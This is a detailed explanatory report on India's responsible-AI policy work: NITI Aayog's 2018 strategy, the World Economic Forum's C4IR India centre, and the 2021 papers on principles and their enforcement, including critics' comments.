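# The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution India and NITI Aayog's work on responsible AI

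## The 2018 national strategy and the opening of the centre in India

NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the Indian central government's policy think tank. It began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018 on the finance minister's instruction and published a national strategy that June. In October the World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based organisation that promotes cooperation between business and government, opened a technology policy centre in India, with NITI Aayog as the government's coordinator. In 2021 NITI Aayog published two papers on responsible AI, meaning AI whose makers and users guard against harms such as bias, loss of privacy and decisions nobody can explain. Both papers list the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution as "Knowledge partner".

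### The institutions and their powers

Digital Watch's *Indian government think-tank releases discussion paper on national AI strategy* identifies NITI Aayog as a government think-tank. It advises rather than regulates, so it cannot license an AI product or fine a company. By mid-2018 it was writing strategy, bringing ministries together and running trials with outside partners. It was preparing a pilot to detect diabetic eye disease with Microsoft and the device maker Forus Health, and building a crop-yield model for ten poorer districts with IBM. It relied on other bodies for anything with legal force. When it wanted changes to intellectual property rules for AI, it recommended a task force drawn from the Ministry of Corporate Affairs and the government's industrial policy department.

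The Forum offers governments access to companies and experts, as well as staff who draft and test policy, but it has no public authority in India. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is its name for the wave of technologies that includes AI, blockchain and drones, and in 2017 it launched a network of centres under that name (the C4IR network). Jha (2026), in *WEF to launch 5 new centres for 4th Industrial Revolution*, describes the members as "independent national and thematic centres". By January 2026, India had two, one in Mumbai and one in the state of Telangana, and the Forum had announced a third for Andhra Pradesh. The Mumbai centre, C4IR India, opened in October 2018. It writes frameworks and helps run pilots, and ministries, legislators and regulators decide whether to adopt the results.

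### The strategy of June 2018

The finance minister gave NITI Aayog its mandate in the 2018–19 budget speech, asking it to establish a national programme on AI to guide research and development. NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2018, according to a short notice of the same name by the digital-rights group SFLC.in. It is a discussion paper, despite its title. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote in the introduction that it was meant to lay the groundwork for a strategy and deliberately left out execution and cost, pending wider consultation.

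The strategy's theme is "AI for All", by which NITI Aayog meant that India should judge AI by its social benefit and by how widely the gains spread before considering revenue. NITI Aayog also argued that India could become a "garage" where companies build products for export to other developing countries. For example, a tuberculosis test developed for Indian clinics could serve South East Asia or Africa.

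NITI Aayog used the same reasoning to choose its five focus sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. Banks and manufacturers in India were already buying AI because it was profitable, so NITI Aayog looked for sectors where private companies alone would not deliver what society needed. Agriculture is the clearest case. It employs about half of India's workforce, but a McKinsey analysis that NITI Aayog cited had ranked it in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI.

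The recommendations fall into four groups in the paper's closing list of government actions.

| Group | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Research | Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) for basic research; International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs) for applications; a shared computing platform; an international laboratory modelled on CERN |
| Skills | Incentives for new jobs such as data annotation; certified training; AI courses for postgraduates from other fields |
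| Adoption | A national marketplace for data, annotation and finished models; open government datasets; support for start-ups |
| Responsible AI | Ethics councils at the research centres; a data protection law; guidelines for each sector; research on privacy-preserving methods |

NITI Aayog planned the ICTAIs as industry-led institutes for applied research. They are unrelated to the Forum's centres, despite the similar name.

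Responsible AI had a less settled place in the scheme than the table suggests. The chapter introducing the recommendations lists the main themes as research, access to data, adoption and reskilling, and treats ethics, privacy, security and intellectual property as concerns common to all of them. Responsible AI has its own heading only in the closing list. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI* (2021) follows that list when it summarises the strategy, with guidelines for responsible AI as the fourth heading. The strategy gives no figure for the ethics councils, but, despite Kant's introduction, its research chapter gives cost ranges of 50 to 100 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) for each CORE and 200 to 500 crore over five years for each ICTAI.

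### Ethics, privacy and oversight

The strategy gives five of its more than one hundred pages to a chapter on ethics, privacy and security, subtitled 'Towards a "Responsible AI"'. The chapter opens with the point that human officials, judges and regulators are biased too, and that an algorithm that weighs more factors may be fairer than they are. NITI Aayog nevertheless wanted much higher standards of privacy and protection for AI tools than for people.

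The 2018 strategy rejected the view, common among developers, that algorithms are neutral, because the data they learn from may carry old prejudices. It proposed looking for bias in each use, assessing its effect and then reducing the bias. NITI Aayog itself called this approach reactive and presented it as a stopgap until researchers find something better.

The transparency problem was the "black box", in which people can see what goes into a model and what comes out, but little of what happens in between. NITI Aayog argued that publishing the code would not help much, since few buyers of AI systems could read it. It asked instead for "explainability", meaning an account of a decision that a non-specialist can follow. It also cautioned that people who know which factors count may change their behaviour to game the system. Its main example was a research programme of DARPA, the American military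 research agency, to build models that explain their own reasoning. The chapter described no comparable Indian project. NITI Aayog set no rule about when a citizen should be entitled to an explanation, though it noted that French law already granted this right for administrative decisions made by algorithm.

The privacy proposals are more concrete. A committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna was then drafting a data protection law, and NITI Aayog endorsed the committee's seven principles, including informed consent, collecting as little data as possible, and penalties strong enough to deter. Alongside the law, it wanted rules for particular sectors, regular comparison with European standards, impact assessments by developers, research collaboration and a public awareness campaign in several languages. One of the research topics was differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how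 much anyone can learn about a single person from published results, whatever other data they hold.

Accountability comes under the heading of security, and here NITI Aayog borrowed from aviation. Flying became safe, it argued, because investigators study every accident to find what failed, and AI needs something similar. But it proposed no investigator. It moved straight to liability and sketched "one possible framework" with four parts:

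- A developer would be liable for negligence. Under the alternative, strict liability, it would pay for harm even if it had taken every care.
- Developers who take proper steps to design, test, monitor and improve a product would have a safe harbour that limits what they owe.
- Each company involved would pay only for its own share of the damage.
- A lawsuit would need actual harm. Fear of future damage would not be enough.

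Although each part is defensible alone, together they favour developers. An injured person would have to prove actual damage and a lack of care, and might have to pursue several companies to recover the full amount.

NITI Aayog suggested a consortium of ethics councils that would define standard practice, along the lines of OpenAI's charter. The executive summary puts a council at each CORE, while the closing list extends the councils to the ICTAIs and adds monitoring to their duties. Neither version covers hospitals, police forces or companies that only use AI. The role of a second proposed body, the Centre for Studies on Technological Sustainability, also varies within the document. In the research chapter it works mostly on pricing, market reach and international partnerships, but in the closing list it handles ethics, privacy and legal questions.

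In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a June 2018 brief from the Centre for Internet and Society, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed the strategy as a significant step but found it inadequate on privacy, ethics, fairness, accessibility and accountability. They also noted that the strategy left out defence, although India chaired the international expert group on autonomous weapons that year, and uses of AI for disabled people, which an earlier task force had made one of its ten domains.

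### Who wrote the strategy

Anna Roy, an adviser at NITI Aayog, signed the acknowledgements. She thanked four colleagues who helped write the report (Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru) and three more who gave inputs. From outside NITI Aayog, she thanked P. Anandan and his team at the Wadhwani Institute for AI, Manish Gupta of the company Videoken, and Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, as well as nVIDIA, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, Accenture and the Indian software industry association NASSCOM. She thanked Accenture separately for its part in producing the report.

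The strategy mentions the World Economic Forum only once, in a footnote citing it for the number of science and engineering graduates India produced in 2016. The visible outside influence came from consultancies and technology companies. McKinsey supplied the survey of other countries' strategies, and the description of the proposed computing platform credits nVIDIA, which sells the chips such a platform would need. Other records agree with the document on its authorship. The OECD's policy database, in its entry *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, lists NITI Aayog as the responsible government body, and Salzburg Global's speaker profile *Arnab Kumar* describes him as a co-author.

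World Economic Forum's *India's opportunity and role in shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) discussed a partnership with the Indian government as early as April, two months before the strategy came out. After the strategy's release, an opinion article on the Forum's site, World Economic Forum's *India is a latecomer to AI*, praised it and announced that the partnership would set up a centre in Mumbai. Plans for the centre therefore overlapped with the last months of work on the strategy, and contact between the people involved is quite possible, though the strategy's text contains no evidence of it. NITI Aayog's model for an institution devoted to data ethics was a new British government centre, not the Forum's network.

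### The launch in October 2018

Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated C4IR India in New Delhi on 11 October 2018, about four months after the strategy was published. He called it the fourth such centre in the world, after those in San Francisco, Tokyo and Beijing, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi inaugurates Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*. He also said his government was open to changing policy to benefit from the new technologies, according to the news agency PTI's report in Eastern Mirror, *Fourth Industrial Revolution to change nature of jobs* (2018).

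According to the World Economic Forum's press release (2018), the centre would "co-design" policy frameworks and protocols with the national government, businesses, academics, start-ups and international organisations. NITI Aayog would represent the government in the partnership and coordinate the centre's work among the ministries. Kant also promised that NITI Aayog and the centre would run pilots together. The release does not define co-design or specify who decides the final text when the centre and a ministry disagree.

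The centre began with two national projects, neither of them about ethics. The AI project was to widen access to data so that schools, hospitals and farms could adopt AI faster. The other concerned smart contracts, which are agreements that a blockchain program carries out automatically. The AI project fits the strategy's proposals on adoption, where NITI Aayog had named a lack of usable data as a main barrier and proposed a marketplace to fix it. Kant's remarks at the launch, on opening up innovation in the "artificial intelligence value chain", also used the strategy's vocabulary. This suggests that the centre started from an agenda NITI Aayog had already written down, though a shared interest in data could also explain the overlap.

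State governments had their own projects with the centre. Maharashtra planned to map farmland with drones. A group of officials, companies and civil society bodies, including farmers' organisations, would design a platform for using the data in a "responsible and equitable" way. Andhra Pradesh also signed up to pilot policies. The centre was to share its findings with the teams in San Francisco, Tokyo and Beijing.

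### Legal form, funding and staff

The centre appears to be part of the Forum's Indian office. World Economic Forum's *C4IR India*, the centre's official page, gives its address as the Forum's India Liaison Office, in Reliance Corporate Park in Navi Mumbai. Purushottam Kaushik, who heads the centre, joined the Forum in March 2020 after a career in telecoms, IT and consulting, according to Smart Cities Asia's *Purushottam Kaushik*, which gives him a title that also links the centre to the liaison office. This seems hard to reconcile with the description of the network's members as independent. The Telangana centre is a separate affiliate that the Forum set up with the state government in February 2023.

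The official page describes C4IR India as a collaboration that NITI Aayog coordinates. It does not give the centre's legal form, budget or funders, and the centre's address in a corporate park does not show who funds it. The page also does not mention a written agreement with NITI Aayog, though one may well exist and may be public elsewhere.

Piyush Gupta, who works on the adoption and regulation of AI at the centre, came from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, according to the World Economic Forum's *Piyush Gupta*. A similar move by someone from the team behind the 2018 strategy would be an obvious channel of influence, but none of the seven NITI Aayog colleagues whom Roy thanked is among the 17 staff listed on the official page, in a version from about 2025. The list leaves out anyone who left before then, so it does not rule out that Punit Shukla or another of the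 seven once worked at the centre.

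## Consultations from 2019 and the February 2021 principles

NITI Aayog returned to the ethics of AI in late 2019, this time with the Forum's help. After about fifteen months of consultation, it published *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), which proposes seven principles for anyone in India who builds, buys or runs an AI system.

### From the first workshop to publication

The World Economic Forum article *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (August 2020) gives the fullest account of the early meetings. According to the article, C4IR India facilitated the whole consultation and organised a workshop in December 2019 that led to a working document. AI ethics experts from around the world discussed the document on 21 July 2020, and NITI Aayog then opened it to public comment. The article is listed on the Forum's author page for Arunima Sarkar, one of the two Forum staff acknowledged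 in Part 1, so it is a participant's account. It carries the usual disclaimer that the views are not the Forum's.

The working document, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), is a set of slides. It asked for comments by 20 August, preferably by email to Anna Roy of NITI Aayog, and said its contents did not necessarily reflect NITI Aayog's views.

These dates fit the foreword to Part 1, written in February 2021, in which Rajiv Kumar, then NITI Aayog's vice chairman, described consultations over the previous 15 months. That puts their start at about November 2019. He mentioned talks between ministries, large international consultations, one-to-one conversations with AI ethics experts, and public comment. The Forum's article does not connect the centre with the talks between ministries.

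Later papers differ slightly on who began the consultations. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022) says they "were initiated in collaboration with" the Forum in 2019, without specifying who took the first step. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Adopting the Framework* (2024), a revised edition of the same text, says they were "initiated by the NITI Aayog in collaboration with" the Forum. The two versions are compatible, and the change may only be a stylistic edit. The 2024 edition also carries a disclaimer in which NITI Aayog declines responsibility for the contents. However, its wording agrees with the Forum's article, which says that NITI Aayog develops the paper and the centre supports it by running meetings.

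All seven principles were already in the July 2020 draft, under the names that Part 1 later used, so neither that month's expert meeting nor the public comments can have produced the list. It came from earlier work: the December workshop, NITI Aayog's own drafting, its reading about AI failures abroad and its interviews with agencies using AI in India. The workshop was C4IR India's best opportunity to shape the principles, but the Forum's article does not give its agenda, participants or proposals. The participants may have drawn up the list or only responded to one that NITI Aayog brought.

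### Nine risks

NITI Aayog limited Part 1 to "narrow AI", meaning systems for specific tasks that would ordinarily need an expert. It excluded artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, hypothetical systems that would match or surpass people in every area. This made the paper manageable in 2021, when most of the Indian examples were systems such as crowd-counting cameras and breast cancer screening. The definition poorly fits the general-purpose chatbots that spread from late 2022, because they are not designed for one task.

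Within that scope, NITI Aayog first looked at risks of harm to people who deal directly with a particular system. It identified seven and gave a real case for most of them.

| Risk of an individual system | Illustration in Part 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody understands the system well enough to deploy it safely | An image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background of the photograph |
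| People cannot find out why it made a particular decision | Doctors assumed IBM's Watson for Oncology was wrong whenever it disagreed with them, and many hospitals abandoned it |
| It treats similar people differently | Amazon's experimental recruitment tool learned from ten years of CVs to rate men above women |
| Its mistakes shut people out of services or benefits | Fraud detection in public health insurance |
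| Responsibility for harm is unclear | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 |
| It intrudes on privacy | Clearview AI trained facial recognition on more than 3 billion images from social media |
| Attackers can manipulate it | A little added noise made a classifier label a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence |

The Uber case shows why accountability is hard to assign. American accident investigators found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on their drivers. Any of these failures could be partly to blame, and a person who sues must first establish what went wrong. The 2018 strategy had praised this kind of accident investigation in aviation, but neither it nor Part 1 proposes an Indian investigator for AI.

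People can also lose privacy when nobody publishes their personal data. In a "membership inference" attack, an outsider queries a trained model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a diagnostic model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data may reveal that the person has the disease.

The other two risks affect society at large, including people who never use the system. One is the loss of jobs to automation. In response, NITI Aayog proposed more research, retraining and protection for workers in new kinds of employment such as gig work. The other is psychological profiling for political manipulation. The example given is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it also collected their friends'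 data, affecting up to 87 million users in all, including 562,455 in India.

### From the Constitution to the principles

NITI Aayog thought Indian law already covered most of these harms. It argued, for example, that although no Indian anti-discrimination law mentions AI, these laws also do not specify how a decision must be made, so they apply to a biased decision whether a clerk or an algorithm made it. Other areas needed new or adjusted rules, and Parliament had not yet passed the 2019 data protection bill. NITI Aayog was wary of legislating for a technology that was still changing quickly. It preferred common principles for everyone, with stricter measures for riskier uses.

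NITI Aayog drew those principles from "constitutional morality", a phrase Indian judges use for the values of the Constitution as a whole, including its commitment to a diverse and inclusive society. Judges place those values above prevailing social attitudes when the two conflict, which lets a court uphold a minority's rights against the majority. NITI Aayog cited the Supreme Court in two cases, *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, both about the criminal ban on gay sex. The first citation is imprecise, because the Delhi High Court was the court that relied on constitutional morality in *Naz Foundation*, in 2009. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, then reached the same result as the High Court in *Navtej Johar* in 2018.

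Part 1 then lists the relevant provisions. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, and Articles 15 and 16 forbid discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste and sex while permitting affirmative action. Courts have read rights to healthcare and privacy into the right to life in Article 21. Article 38 directs the state to reduce economic inequality. From this material, and from the nine risks, NITI Aayog arrived at seven principles:

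1. Safety and reliability: a system should work as intended throughout its life, with safeguards for those it affects, and with redress and compensation if it causes unexpected harm.
2. Equality: it must treat people equally when their circumstances are the same in the respects that matter to the decision.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: it should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, deepen historic social divisions or unfairly exclude people from services. Anyone should be able to afford to challenge an adverse decision.
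4. Privacy and security: the data that trains it should stay private and secure, and only authorised people should have access.
5. Transparency: developers should record how it is designed and how it works, and open it to outside audit as far as possible.
6. Accountability: everyone who designs, develops or deploys it must answer for their actions, assess its likely effects, arrange audits and provide a way to complain.
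7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and should not disturb "social harmony in community relationships".

The principles are more loosely based on the Constitution than their legal language suggests. Those on equality, discrimination and privacy correspond closely to its articles. Safety has a weaker connection, through the right to life. No principle covers job losses, although they are one of the nine risks and Article 38 would have provided a basis.

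The seventh principle is the hardest to reconcile with constitutional morality, the doctrine behind the list. That doctrine is meant to protect people whose claims offend the majority, and such claims often disturb social harmony. An official could cite the seventh principle against a system that helps a minority publicise its grievances, and Part 1 has no rule for deciding whether social harmony or the minority's protection should take priority.

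Equality also raises the practical question of which circumstances count as relevant. A university admissions system that ignores caste treats applicants alike in one sense, but affirmative action may require it to take caste into account. NITI Aayog left that decision to whoever sets the fairness goals for each project.

### The health insurer and the self-assessment guide

The most detailed Indian example in Part 1 concerns the National Health Authority, which runs the public health insurance scheme PM-JAY. Patients receive treatment at approved hospitals without paying, and the scheme reimburses the hospital. An AI system checks the claims for fraud. When it flags a claim, it sends the reasons to the state's anti-fraud unit, which investigates. The patient's treatment goes ahead regardless, and the hospital receives payment once it has resolved the queries.

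The Authority also used the tender to discourage false alarms. It based 8% of each bid's score on the system's ability to learn from feedback, reduce false positives and handle errors. Part of the vendor's payment depends on the proportion of flagged cases that prove to be fraud. A vendor could raise that proportion by flagging only the most blatant frauds, so the tender sets a minimum for the number and total value of frauds that the system must catch.

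Under this arrangement, a mistake affects the hospital rather than the patient, and a hospital can usually bear a delay better than a sick person can. A human investigator also receives the reasons for each flag. However, the case is limited evidence for the principles. The Authority was already using the system when Part 1 came out, so the case illustrates the principles without testing them. NITI Aayog gave no error rates and did not discuss how long an honest hospital might wait for its money. The Authority was also among the bodies that commented on the paper.

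An appendix turns the principles into a self-assessment guide for organisations that develop, buy or operate AI, with questions and suggested actions for eight stages: defining the problem, collecting data, labelling it, choosing a model, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. The suggested first steps are to form an ethics committee that includes social scientists as well as technical staff, estimate how much harm the system could do, and set up a complaints procedure, ideally free to use. Public bodies and companies buying a system should write its fairness goals and the vendor's responsibilities into the procurement documents.

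In its later steps, the guide recommends measuring how much the people who label data agree, since their disagreements can carry bias into the model. Evaluators are supposed to calculate error rates separately for different population groups, because a good average can hide poor results for one of them. The ethics committee then reviews the system before launch. But the guide sets no pass mark, doesn't require anyone to publish the answers, and has no penalty for skipping it. NITI Aayog described it as an incomplete list that would need regular updating, and left enforcement to a second paper.

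### Criticism of the draft

The Centre for Internet and Society, which had found the 2018 strategy inadequate on ethics, was more positive about the July 2020 draft. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon called it the first policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights, whereas earlier ones had referred more vaguely to "ethical AI". They mainly objected that avoiding harm was too modest an aim. They wanted the principles to also give people more power and choice, without forcing them, for example, to give up privacy to receive welfare.

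Mohandas and colleagues also thought that an explanation is not enough when the state uses AI on its citizens. A person may understand why the police singled them out and still be unable to do anything about it. In such cases, they argued, the system should only assist a human decision-maker. They proposed a moratorium where the harm could be serious and nobody can predict the effects, including in policing and the courts. They wanted contracts to make private partners in public projects answerable for violations of fundamental rights, and to include a warning that developers may have to reveal source code if someone challenges the algorithm in court.

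Part 1 does not discuss individual comments, but three changes from the draft match theirs:

- The critics asked for a definition of AI, and Part 1 has one.
- They pointed out that the "user" of facial recognition is the police officer, not the person whose face it scans. The draft had asked whether "users" could understand a decision. Part 1 asks the same about "relevant stakeholders", and counts people affected by the decision among them.
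- They wrote that AI systems must be designed "to enable fundamental rights". The draft had rested the principles on AI being "used beneficially", while Part 1 rests them on designing AI "in a manner that enables fundamental rights".

The wording of the third is close enough to suggest that NITI Aayog used the comments. That is not certain, because the draft already invoked constitutional rights on another slide and other readers may have made the same point. NITI Aayog did not adopt the moratorium, and it kept a phrase about India as a "test bed" for AI innovations, although the critics had warned against using Indians as guinea pigs for untested products.

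### The credits and the Knowledge partner

Anna Roy signed the acknowledgements, as she had in 2018. She credited Rohit Satish and Tanay Mahindru of NITI Aayog with the writing; Mahindru had also worked on the 2018 strategy. She thanked the "World Economic Forum Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as Knowledge partner in developing the approach document. That name does not mention India and could refer to the C4IR network or to one of its centres. She also thanked Kay Firth-Butterfield and Arunima Sarkar of the Forum for their contributions.

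Firth-Butterfield's post was global. An undated profile, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, lists her as the Forum's project head for AI and machine learning at the San Francisco centre. The World Economic Forum's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* describes her as its former head of AI and a former executive committee member. She was also vice-chair of an ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Roy thanked the IEEE separately, and the July draft listed it among the international bodies whose standards India's principles should fit. Any influence Firth-Butterfield had could therefore have reflected the IEEE's ideas as well as the Forum's.

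It is harder to tell where Sarkar worked between 2019 and 2021. INSEAD Knowledge's *Arunima Sarkar*, a short undated biography, describes her as AI lead of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution but doesn't name a country. The World Economic Forum's current page for C4IR India lists her first on the team, with a title that covers the wider network. An earlier version of the page, from about 2025, did not list her, so the current listing doesn't show where she worked then.

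The best evidence for the Indian centre's part in Part 1 is therefore the August 2020 article, not the credits. The centre's own publicity adds little. Kaushik (2021) presented its work in *Role and potential of 4IR technologies for inclusive and sustainable development*, a set of slides from July 2021, five months after Part 1 came out. He listed AI and data policy among its fields and "Responsible AI" as an element of a national programme, but did not mention Part 1. The slides were mostly about farming, health and other uses of technology, so he may have had no reason to mention it.

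These papers do not define "Knowledge partner", but an organisation with that title can do most of the work on a paper whose credits name NITI Aayog staff as writers. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank, was the Knowledge Partner for the 2022 paper on facial recognition. The acknowledgements again named NITI Aayog staff for the writing, but the 2024 edition states that Vidhi conducted the study with NITI Aayog's money. This does not show that the Forum did most of the work in 2021. Part 1 describes no study by the Forum and no payment to it, and the Forum's only specific task on record is organising and facilitating consultations.

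Microsoft "enabled" the legal inputs, which could mean that its own lawyers wrote them or that it paid for outside advice. Roy thanked Google, the Wadhwani Institute for AI, Vidhi, ministries and regulators including the central bank, and several academics, including Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. CeRAI, a research centre there, reports that Ravindran and his team contributed to both 2021 papers and that NITI Aayog commissioned studies for the work. Satish and Syal (2021) thanked Sarkar again in the second paper, *Approach Document for India*.

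Part 1 refers to the Forum's work in two places. A footnote cites a Forum white paper on AI governance for the view that governments should balance "soft governance", such as voluntary guidelines, with regulation according to the use and its risks. Elsewhere, NITI Aayog lists the Forum's Global AI Action Alliance, which promotes trustworthy AI, among initiatives that also include American military research programmes. The footnote is more interesting because the idea it supports is central to the paper's approach to regulation. But that idea could also have come from other sources. According to the Forum's article, experts in the consultations already favoured grading AI uses by risk by August 2020, and Part 1 also describes European plans for special oversight of high-risk sectors. The writers knew the white paper, but the citation does not establish whether they learned the idea from it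 or added it to support a view they already held.

The July draft does not mention the Forum, but this is weak evidence against its involvement because the draft is a set of slides, which carry fewer citations and credits than a finished paper. The copy on NITI Aayog's website also seems to be incomplete, since Mohandas and colleagues commented on slides about university ethics courses that it does not contain. Part 1's last appendix describes tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM for documenting models and datasets, but this is similarly weak evidence that the companies were involved. Google and Microsoft appear in the acknowledgements, but IBM does not, and NITI Aayog could have found all three tools in published research.

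## The August 2021 paper on putting the principles into practice

Part 1 left enforcement to a second paper, *Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI* (Part 2), which NITI Aayog published in August 2021. In it, Satish and Syal, both of NITI Aayog, set out what government, companies and research institutions should do to put the seven principles into practice. Most of the proposals concern government, which can act as regulator, policymaker and buyer. Like Part 1, the paper is not legally binding.

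### Regulation in proportion to harm

The central rule is that requirements should become stricter and regulators should intervene more as the potential harm from an AI system increases. Satish and Syal rejected a single set of rules for all AI because the risk depends on where and how people use it. NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, the draft that preceded Part 2, gives the example of facial recognition, which can be used to unlock a phone or for surveillance.

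An assessor therefore has to consider more than the software. The assessment should cover the people who design and operate the system, the setting they use it in, any later adjustments and its indirect effects. The treatment then depends on the result:

- **Low risk:** Companies regulate themselves, and awareness campaigns encourage good practice. Self-regulation may still need supporting arrangements for transparency and complaints.
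- **Unclear risk:** Regulators use a sandbox, which is a supervised trial in a contained environment, or a limited deployment. They watch the effects and develop rules from what they learn.
- **High risk:** If a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practice compulsory.

Hospital software could fall into any of these groups. A program that reminds patients of appointments would probably need only the hospital's own checks. A new program that ranks emergency patients by urgency might go through a supervised trial first, if nobody knew how well it worked on Indian patients. If the trial showed that the program's errors could delay urgent treatment, the health authorities could make testing and a complaints procedure compulsory.

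Existing sector regulators would stay in charge "for the time being", which Satish and Syal thought would avoid conflicting rules and extra paperwork. The securities regulator, SEBI, had already told mutual funds to report their use of AI, and the National Digital Health Mission had set up a sandbox for health products. Older laws matter too. Indian judges must give reasons for their findings, so a program that took over part of their work would probably have to be explainable.

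New legislation would come later, as high-risk uses mature. One candidate is the law of electronic evidence, which Satish and Syal thought did not cover biometrics or predictive policing (software that forecasts crime). That law only governs what a court may accept as evidence, so it does not settle whether the police should use such software at all. Part 2 does not propose the moratorium on such uses that critics of Part 1's draft had wanted. Its scale has no prohibited category, although an appendix describes the European Commission's April 2021 proposal to ban a few uses outright.

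The scheme is weakest on how to sort systems into these groups. The central rule refers to potential harm, but the test for high risk is whether harm is highly likely. A system that rarely fails but could kill someone when it does might not be classed as high risk, unless the danger also counted as a violation of fundamental rights. The Australian framework summarised in the same appendix handles this better because it combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

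Part 2 also leaves it to a new advisory council to list the high-risk uses with the sector authorities. Until they do, a company would often have to classify its own product and would have a reason to choose the low-risk group. This matters most in fields without a strong regulator. The draft's examples of sector regulators come only from health and finance, and it is not obvious who would supervise a recruitment tool like the Amazon one described in Part 1.

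It is also unclear whether compliance at the top level would be mandatory. The conclusion recommends "mandatory adherence" to the principles for high-risk AI, but the chapter on companies states only that the government "may mandate" responsible practice for such uses.

### Public purchasing and other measures

Satish and Syal put more weight on the government's role as a customer. The private sector had helped develop most of the AI systems the government was using, so a requirement in public contracts would reach many developers without a new law. Companies that wanted the work would have a commercial reason to build in safeguards from the start. The government could set the same condition for companies taking part in its innovation competitions.

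For each kind of use, officials would need indicators of trustworthiness and ways to measure them, including tests in sandboxes. Model tender documents would guide buyers and settle who is liable if someone uses the system in a way that violates the principles. However, Part 2 does not supply the indicators or the model documents. It also warns against extra layers of approval because, it says, Indian procurement already has inefficient monitoring and weak accountability.

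For start-ups that might worry about the cost of compliance, Satish and Syal suggested making one member of the leadership team responsible for it and using online courses and open tools. These measures are cheap, but none lets outsiders check the product. Elsewhere they mentioned external audits as an option for companies, along with internal ethics boards and self-assessment.

Another obstacle is the lack of detailed public data. To find out whether a system treats a disadvantaged group unfairly, developers need data that represents the group well. The government collects such data across Indian society but publishes it as summary statistics, which are of little use for training or testing a model. Satish and Syal wanted the government to find ways to release more detailed data, altered where necessary to protect privacy. They acknowledged that privacy and fairness can conflict here, and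 left the balance to future data-sharing policies.

For research, Satish and Syal looked to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that in 2020 began requiring authors to describe the wider effects of their work. Some researchers objected that they had no clear way to determine those effects. Satish and Syal suggested that the government monitor such experiments and then consider requiring similar statements from the researchers it funds.

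### The Council for Ethics and Technology

NITI Aayog proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology, an independent national advisory body, to keep policies consistent across the many regulators, ministries and states involved. The Council's remit would cover all digital technology, including networked sensors that give disaster warnings and virtual-reality devices that track their users' location.

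The Council's members would include experts in computer science, law, the humanities and social sciences, the environment, national security, cybersecurity and the sectors concerned, along with representatives of civil society, industry and technical standards bodies. It could bring in further experts and form subgroups for particular technologies or sectors.

Satish and Syal gave it work in each of the four areas where they wanted government to act:

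| Area | The Council's work |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Help regulators choose measures that match the risk; find standards and benchmarks suited to India |
| Policy | Advise ministries; publish research; coordinate policies across sectors |
| Procurement | Write model tender documents and operating procedures for expert committees |
| Awareness | Create a training programme on ethics and technology with government departments |

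The Council would also work with the states, drawing on their experience and writing guidelines for setting up state committees. Telangana and Tamil Nadu already had their own policies on responsible AI, and Satish and Syal feared that companies would exploit gaps in states with weaker policies.

The Council would have no power to make binding rules or punish anyone. The draft's reason was that existing regulators are best placed to enforce rules. Satish and Syal added that the Council must not become another layer of supervision that holds back innovation. But a regulator could ignore the Council's advice. The Council's independence would depend on details that Part 2 omits, such as who appoints the members, who pays for the staff and which ministry, if any, hosts it. Companies would have seats on the Council and help decide which of their products are high-risk, yet there is no rule on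 conflicts of interest.

### Changes from the working document

The enforcement draft was a set of slides, open for comment until 15 January 2021. NITI Aayog had therefore planned how to enforce the principles before it published the final principles in February. The draft already proposed the Council with the same name, the same advisory status and most of the same members as in the final paper, which added experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity.

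The draft was much more specific about AI that the government buys. It suggested that an "Ethical Committee" could oversee each system from procurement to operation, and supplied model terms of reference. The committee would weigh the potential harm against the benefits, recommend whether to approve the system and decide how much review it needed, including an outside audit. It would make sure that people could afford to challenge the system's decisions and that whistleblowers were protected. It would have to document every review, including the risks it found and its members' comments.

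The model committee would have a chairperson and a secretary from the organisation itself, experts in data science, law and the sector concerned, a social scientist or ethicist, and at least one representative of the people with a stake in the system. Members were to have no conflict of interest.

The final paper reduced all this to a single paragraph about an expert committee that might be set up, depending on the project. The committee would still try to ensure that the project followed the principles, and it might include social scientists and lawyers. But the paper dropped the seat for affected people and the duties on complaints, whistleblowers and record-keeping.

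| Subject | Working document | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bought by government | Possible ethics committee, accountable for compliance | Possible expert committee, with no detailed duties |
| Meaning of high risk | Potential for significant harm to individuals | Potential to violate fundamental rights, or a high likelihood of harm |
| Checks on high-risk uses by companies | Self-declaration or independent audit, depending on the risk | No particular check required |
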